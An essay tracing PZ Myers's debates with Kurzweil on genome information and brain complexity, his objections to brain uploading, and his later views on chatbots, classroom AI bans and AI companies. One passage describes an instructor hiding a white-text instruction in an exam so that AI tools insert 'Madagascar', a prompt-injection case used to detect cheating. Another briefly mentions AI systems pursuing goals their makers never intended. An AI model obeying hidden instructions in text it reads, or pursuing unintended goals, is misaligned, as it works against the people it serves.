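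Myers was right that no two pyramidal neurons are identical, but a short set of rules that includes some randomness can produce a billion different cells. Copying one particular person's brain would require much more information about those differences, because the copy would have to include all the accidents that shaped that brain.

Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is too low for a losslessly compressed genome. Lossless compression has to preserve every base, and programs designed for DNA typically save only about a fifth of the space, because most repeated sequences have mutated and no longer match exactly. The figure makes more sense as a guess at how much of the genome does anything useful. His principle is sounder, because the limit would still apply at the full 800 million bytes.

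### What the cell and the world supply

Kurzweil's calculation measures the information in the genome but leaves out everything else an embryo needs to build a brain. In Myers's distinction between data and program, the genome is the data, and it does nothing on its own. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA and makes proteins, and the laws of physics and chemistry determine how those proteins fold and stick together. A programmer would have to supply all of this.

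The genome also encodes some of the machinery, since genes specify the proteins that read genes. In 2005 Kurzweil argued that counting the rest would not change the order of magnitude of his estimate. That may be true for an embryo, but in 2010 he and Sejnowski were talking about lines of code.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages can add a large constant to it. DNA is, in effect, code that runs on a machine made of molecules. Software that started from the genome would have to simulate that machine, and might need enormous computing power even if the program were short. Software that skipped the embryo and reproduced only what the neurons do could be shorter or longer than 25 million bytes. Its length can't be determined from the size of the genome, so Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code doesn't follow.

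The neurologist Steven Novella raised a further problem in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He wrote that, from a developmental point of view, there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the motor system needs to work against gravity. He concluded that the genome limits the brain's complexity much less than Kurzweil supposed.

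How much less depends on how much of the design comes from the environment. Light and gravity are essential, but someone building an artificial brain could provide them, or a substitute, without knowing much about neurons. A language contains far more information, but Kurzweil had already set aside that kind of learning.

### How hard is the result to understand?

Kurzweil's argument also assumes that a short description is an understandable one. In the Edge talk, he said that people would be able to reverse-engineer the brain "since it's a level of complexity we can manage". This does not follow, because a cipher program and its key can fit on a page and still produce gigabytes of output that nobody can trace back to the key.

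Myers's argument was much stronger here. RHEB is a good example of how little a sequence reveals about a protein's function, though it is a poor example of how much information the genome contains. Its instructions fit into 138 bytes, yet biologists had to experiment on several other proteins to learn what it does. Myers thought that understanding the brain would take physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development together, and he saw "a long hard slog ahead" in all of them.

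Kurzweil did not deny that this work was necessary. In a reply to other critics, quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He and Myers disagreed mainly about how long that understanding would take.

Novella placed himself somewhere between Myers and Kurzweil on this question. He accepted that many technologies improve exponentially, citing the Human Genome Project as a good example. According to Kurzweil, sceptical biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, but the project still finished early. Novella objected that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas each advance in understanding the brain exposes more complexity. He gave speech recognition as an example of a technology with diminishing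 returns, though it has improved enormously since 2010.

Novella expected artificial brains eventually but would not guess when. He also noticed that Kurzweil had promised to explain only the brain's "basic functions", a goal so vague that Kurzweil could claim success at any time. Myers accused Kurzweil of choosing dates so far ahead that nobody would remember to check them. This is unfair to the 2029 forecast, since Kurzweil has repeated that specific year for decades, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to understand "basic principles". Novella agreed more with Myers overall, though he thought Myers had been too harsh.

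### Protein structure and protein function

Myers ended his first post with predictions of his own. One was that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get "a complete description of all of its functions". He also guaranteed that biologists would not have worked out every function and interaction of the brain's proteins by experiment, and both predictions proved correct.

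The first was almost certain to be right, though. By his own account, a protein's effects depend on the state of the other proteins in its cell and in neighboring cells, so a sequence alone could never be enough, no matter how good the computer was.

Predicting protein structure turned out to be easier. In 2010 Myers wrote that scientists had not even solved the problem of how a sequence folds into a protein, which he called "an essential first step". In November 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, in a test using structures that researchers had worked out but not yet published.

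A protein's shape can suggest which molecules will bind to it. But a biologist could not tell from its shape that RHEB has opposite effects on MTORC1 and MTORC2, or how strong those effects are in a particular cell. Newer programs predict how proteins fit with other molecules, and some suggest likely functions, often as standard labels such as the type of reaction an enzyme carries out. As of 2026, these predictions help biologists choose which experiments to do, but they are still far from the complete description Myers had in mind.

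AlphaFold 2 is nevertheless awkward for his view of scientific progress. Within about ten years of his post, it largely solved the problem of predicting individual protein shapes, without simulating folding step by step. Kurzweil called experts' failure to anticipate such tools "scientist's pessimism". But AlphaFold 2 could learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had determined over several decades. Nobody has a comparable collection that matches genomes to detailed descriptions of how the resulting brains work.

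## Brain uploading and present-day AI

Kurzweil wanted to build machines that use the brain's principles. Brain uploading, also called whole brain emulation, is a proposal to scan one particular brain in detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. The usual version relies on electron microscopy, so the scan destroys the original brain. Myers had spent a year trying to photograph a single synapse with electron microscopy, without success.

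Myers set out his objections in a July 2012 post on Freethought Blogs, *And everyone gets a robot pony*. The title refers to his comparison of uploaders to 19th-century engineers who hoped to improve transport by replacing horses' muscles with hydraulics. He was answering the blogger Chris Hallquist, who had recommended *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Myers attributed the paper to "a couple of philosophers". Bostrom is a philosopher, but Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

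### Preserving the tissue

Myers began with fixation, writing that even in a zebrafish brain a few hundred micrometres long, strong aldehydes take hundreds of milliseconds to work, and the tissue degenerates in the meantime. Slamming a specimen against a block cooled with liquid helium takes only 0.1 milliseconds, but the results are excellent only within about 5 micrometres of the surface, and by 20 micrometres ice crystals have disrupted the tissue. He concluded that the best methods might save the outermost layer of cells in a human brain but lose the fine fibres beneath it, and that a scanner would record "the dying brain".

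Those figures apply to freezing without antifreeze. Chemicals called cryoprotectants let tissue vitrify, or harden like glass without forming ice, so cooling can be much slower. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth described work from 2015 and earlier in which the company 21st Century Medicine vitrified slices of rat and rabbit hippocampus. The slices were half a millimetre thick, 25 times the depth at which Myers said ice ruins a sample. After months at −130 °C, the rewarmed slices still showed electrical activity and could still strengthen their synapses.

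The same method failed on whole brains because pumping cryoprotectant through the blood vessels dried out the tissue. The company solved this by pumping in glutaraldehyde, a fixative, before the cryoprotectant, a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Hayworth imaged samples from rabbit and pig brains preserved this way and could trace the nerve fibres and see the synapses clearly. He was not a neutral judge of the field's prospects, since he wants such a procedure for himself, but he had also started a prize to test whether anyone could do it. The method won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain.

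Myers was therefore wrong that the deeper fibres would be lost. He had a stronger case about the state of the tissue, because glutaraldehyde kills cells and chemically alters their proteins. The prizes also provide little evidence about the companies that freeze people after death. Hayworth wrote that such companies had failed for five years to meet his requirements, even with tissue prepared under ideal laboratory conditions. He wanted them to stop selling the service until they could show in animals that it worked.

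### Wiring and molecules

Myers's next objection was that a picture of the wiring would leave out most of what matters. He listed the following things a scan would have to measure:

- the epigenetic state of every nucleus, meaning the chemical marks that affect which genes a cell uses
- the rare molecules in each dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a nerve cell where many synapses form
- molecules on their way from one part of a cell to another
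- the concentration of every ion in every compartment.

Myers knew of no fixation method that preserved all this, and no scanner could read it. He pointed out that nobody could model even a nematode worm with 959 cells.

Preserving the synapses does not answer this objection. The usual reply is that a copy could leave out most of the chemistry. A chemist can predict the speed of a reaction in a beaker of water without following each molecule, and a model of a neuron may only need to send the right signals in response to those it receives. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss several possible levels of detail, including the molecular level.

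Myers answered in the comments that he was criticising a plan to rebuild the brain's parts without first understanding them, which he said would have to include every molecule. He accepted that researchers could instead work out how a region processes its inputs and model that, as some were already doing with parts of the hippocampus. This is a large concession, because most serious proposals for uploading combine the two approaches. They use experiments to learn how each type of cell behaves and a scan to find which cells a person has and how they connect.

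There is also good evidence that memory doesn't depend on the exact state of every ion. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients still have their memories when they wake. Long-term memories must therefore depend on something that lasts through the interruption. It could be the shape of the synapses, which an electron microscope can show, or durable chemical changes, which it might not show.

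Hayworth was replying to Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies the worm *C. elegans*. Hendricks answered with an example of the second kind. When the worms learn to avoid a taste, one form of an insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. Hendricks knew of no evidence that the synapses change shape, though he didn't think anyone had checked with an electron microscope.

Robert McIntyre, who developed the prize-winning method, thought that Hendricks and Hayworth meant different things by "connectome", a map of a brain's connections. Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect to which, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images, including the type of each cell and the probable strength of each synapse. If Hayworth is right, images of a trained worm and an untrained one should differ somewhere, even if the diagram is the same. Researchers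 could test this, and they would learn more about uploading from the test than from another argument about whether every molecule matters.

### One brain in particular

In his 2015 Freethought Blogs post *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, Myers discussed an exchange in the *New York Times*. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller had argued that the brain was so complex that uploading it would not be possible for a very long time. The best map then available covered 1,700 synapses, in a piece of tissue about 12 micrometres on a side, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. Each synapse contains over 1,000 different proteins, and its strength keeps changing. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that technology was also improving and that uploading was a century or two away at most.

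Myers agreed with Miller but saw that Marcus had a good answer to any argument from complexity alone. He added the problem of specificity. Human brains have about the same number of parts in roughly the same arrangement, so a machine could match the complexity of Myers's brain and still be somebody else. People who want to live on as an upload need a nearly exact copy of their brain, which Myers thought would require freezing the brain instantaneously, recording the position and state of every molecule, and restarting the copy all at once.

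He was right that copying a person is harder than building a brain, however fast scanners improve. But he assumed that "nearly exact" means exact to the molecule. One commenter suggested that a copy would only have to resemble him as closely as he resembled himself the night before. Myers replied that yesterday's brain is just as specific as today's, whereas a scanner's errors would be random. He wrote that even if every synapse were within a tenth of a micrometre of its proper place, the copy would be like someone who had survived an electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head.

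He gave no evidence for that comparison, and nobody knows how much error a mind can tolerate. Proteins in the brain wear out and cells replace them, most within days or weeks, so a person's identity can't depend on keeping the same molecules. But small errors in a few trillion synapses might add up to a serious injury.

Myers also doubted that a copy would have any continuity with the original. Hayworth considers this a mistake. He argued that if someone and an exact copy wake in identical rooms, a materialist has no reason to care which room blows up. Hendricks answered that each of the two would still prefer to survive. Neither better microscopes nor embryology will settle this dispute.

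### Running faster

The 2012 post is weakest on speed. Myers quoted a claim that signals travel along axons at 75 metres per second or less, while a software mind could think faster by moving to faster hardware. He objected that brains depend on timing. Some cells respond to small differences in when signals arrive, and synapses weaken or strengthen depending on the intervals between signals. He asked how anyone could increase the speed without disrupting these processes.

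A commenter called Andrew G. pointed out that a simulation has its own clock. Write x for the state of the simulated brain, u for its input, t for simulated time and f for the rules by which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

If the computer runs s times faster than real time, then t = sτ, where τ is the time on the wall clock, and so:

dx/dτ = s · f(x, u)

Every process speeds up by the same factor, so a signal that arrived two milliseconds before another still arrives two simulated milliseconds before it, and the synapses respond as before.

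Myers replied that the brain would then be running very fast "in a sensory deprivation tank" unless someone sped up a model of the whole universe as well. Andrew G. answered that a simulated body and surroundings would be enough, and easier to simulate than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had covered both in the paper Myers was criticising. His objection does apply to an upload that deals with the outside world, because at a thousand times normal speed it would experience a one-second pause in a conversation as almost 17 minutes. That would be unpleasant but wouldn't make the simulation impossible.

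### Emulation in 2026

Mapping has moved quickly since Miller's article. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million synapses, roughly 300,000 times as many as in the 2015 sample. A human brain has roughly 300,000 times as many synapses as the mouse map. Marcus's confidence in technical progress looks reasonable so far, although people still have to correct much of the automated tracing by hand.

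Simulating a brain from a map of its wiring has been slower. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a computer model in which all the neurons share the same simple electrical properties. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This counts against the idea that a model is useless without molecular detail, at least for fairly fixed behaviour.

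In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated body and presented the result as an uploaded fly. Critics dispute the word "uploaded", and Myers's point about specificity explains why. The wiring comes from a real fly, but the properties of the cells are generic, and nobody has shown that the simulation remembers anything that fly had learned. No one has produced a complete working emulation of *C. elegans*, though biologists mapped its 302 neurons in the 1980s. As of December 2026, no one has uploaded the brain of a human or any other mammal.

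### What Myers says about chatbots

Myers wrote in 2012 that he was "not anti-AI" and expected great advances. He has been much less friendly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2024 Freethought Blogs post, *Social media 1, ChatGPT 0*, he discussed a paper that a commenter had offered as evidence that ChatGPT could write scientific reviews. The researchers had given ChatGPT a small set of reviews, asked for a similar one, and had people judge how similar the result was. Myers thought this showed only that ChatGPT was a "dumb cybermonkey".

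Myers's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (Pharyngula, 2026) explains more fully how he thinks these systems work. Richard Dawkins had shown a novel he was writing to Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, and its comments impressed him so much that he told it that it must be conscious. He named it Claudia. When restless legs kept him awake one night and he went back to the conversation, it said it was glad he had returned. Dawkins asked what consciousness could be for if such "creatures" managed without it.

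"There is no 'Claudia'," Myers wrote. He described it as an algorithm that had memorised statements from the internet and assembled a typical response without thinking, "chaining together phrases that were used in similar contexts elsewhere".

This is a poor description of the models of 2026. They learn from enormous amounts of text and memorise some of it, but most of their answers are new. Developers also train them by rewarding successful solutions to problems. By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so there was no existing proof to copy. If thinking means working through an unfamiliar problem to a correct answer, these models can think.

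Myers may still be right about consciousness, which is a separate question. A chatbot's report that it is glad is weak evidence of a feeling, since its training text is full of people saying such things and its developers shape how it talks. But describing the mechanism doesn't rule out consciousness either, any more than describing ions crossing membranes rules it out in people. Myers said that being an evolutionary biologist gave Dawkins no special authority on the subject. The same must apply to a developmental biologist, and Myers doesn't use his own field in this post. He could have repeated his 2012 argument that a brain can't be understood apart from hormones, the body and the senses, all of which a chatbot lacks.

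In November 2026 he returned to the subject in the Pharyngula post *I ain’t afraid of no souls*, prompted by a *Guardian* article in which a priest said he was troubled by Silicon Valley's search for the "soul" of AI.

### In the classroom

Myers's knowledge of AI comes mainly from teaching. In his 2025 Freethought Blogs post *I'm just an old fuddy-duddy, I guess*, mainly a complaint about rushing students through three-year degrees, he expected to be the "stick-in-the-mud" who fails them for using ChatGPT. The next summer, his university required every syllabus to define the permitted uses of AI. His rule was "NO AI ALLOWED", and anyone he caught using it would fail the assignment.

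He explained the rule in Pharyngula's *Technology is killing some people's ability to think* (2026), where he also discussed a case at Alcorn State University in Mississippi. Jason Gibson, an instructor there, had hidden an instruction in white text in an exam question to include the word "Madagascar" where it made no sense. Gibson said 32 of his 35 students failed that part of the exam for using AI. Myers was appalled that the students had neither typed out the question nor read the answer before submitting it.

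His own students write their exams by hand in class, which works however good the models get. They write laboratory reports at home, but he thought AI would be little help with these. He argued that scientific papers follow a formula that is easy to learn, that entering all the data would take longer than writing the report, and that students have to explain the odd results and mistakes that beginners produce, while AI "doesn't cope well with human variation".

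That was a doubtful claim by 2026. Models could by then read a spreadsheet or a photographed notebook, run the statistics and suggest why a result looked wrong. The student would still have to tell them if someone had mixed up two tubes, and Myers also reads drafts, which gives him a chance to ask. His better reason for the ban is that writing a paper is "a fundamental skill". A student who has a machine write the paper misses the practice, and the risk of this is greater if the machine writes it well.

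Ten days later, in Pharyngula's *Would an AI lie to you?* (2026), he said that services offering to do all of someone's research and write the paper made him feel old. He had already objected to universities automating teaching in Freethought Blogs' *Professors are disposable now*, about an Arizona State University app that charged $5 a month for AI-built courses. The app cut up professors' recorded lectures and other materials and recombined them to suit each user. Chris Hanlon, a literature professor there, said that none of the staff whose material appeared in his test course had known about it, and that the clips didn't fit together.

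Myers blamed the view of education as a "fungible collection of 'modules'". He noted that Morris kept its course materials on Canvas, the same system from which Arizona State had taken materials. In August he wrote on Pharyngula that he had to work out a good curriculum with a team of other biologists. His arguments as a teacher concern consent and the coherence of a course, and the one about consent would apply even if the app worked perfectly.

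### The companies and the language of evolution

His criticism of AI companies is mostly economic and political. In a 2024 Freethought Blogs post, *We’re talking big money here, Sam*, he cited estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would take in $3.5 to $4.5 billion that year, spend about $7 billion training its models, and lose about $5 billion. He called the whole thing a "boondoggle", but he was most bothered that the company's median engineer earned a base salary of $300,000, about four times Myers's own, plus $625,000 in stock. One reader answered that the losses were a bet on future profits. The figures show that OpenAI was spending heavily, but they don't measure what its models could do.

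By October 2026 Myers was mainly criticizing the people who run AI companies. In the Pharyngula post *The real danger of AI* (2026), he wrote that the danger was "the colossal assholes who run AI companies", not the computers or the software, and that language models would otherwise be "great tools". This was friendlier to the technology than most of what he had written about it since 2024.

It also bears on the debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. People who fear this usually worry that capable systems will pursue goals their makers never intended. That could happen under decent managers as well as bad ones, so blaming the managers does not address it. Myers does not discuss extinction in his posts on Dawkins, his classroom ban or OpenAI's finances.

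Myers's training is most relevant to his complaint in Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (September 2026) about AI advocates he had come across who used the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Those concepts are easy to misapply to AI. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants, whereas AI training usually adjusts the numbers inside a single model to improve its score. Companies also copy and modify their most successful models, which is closer to selective breeding, but calling AI the next stage of evolution doesn't make its takeover natural or inevitable.
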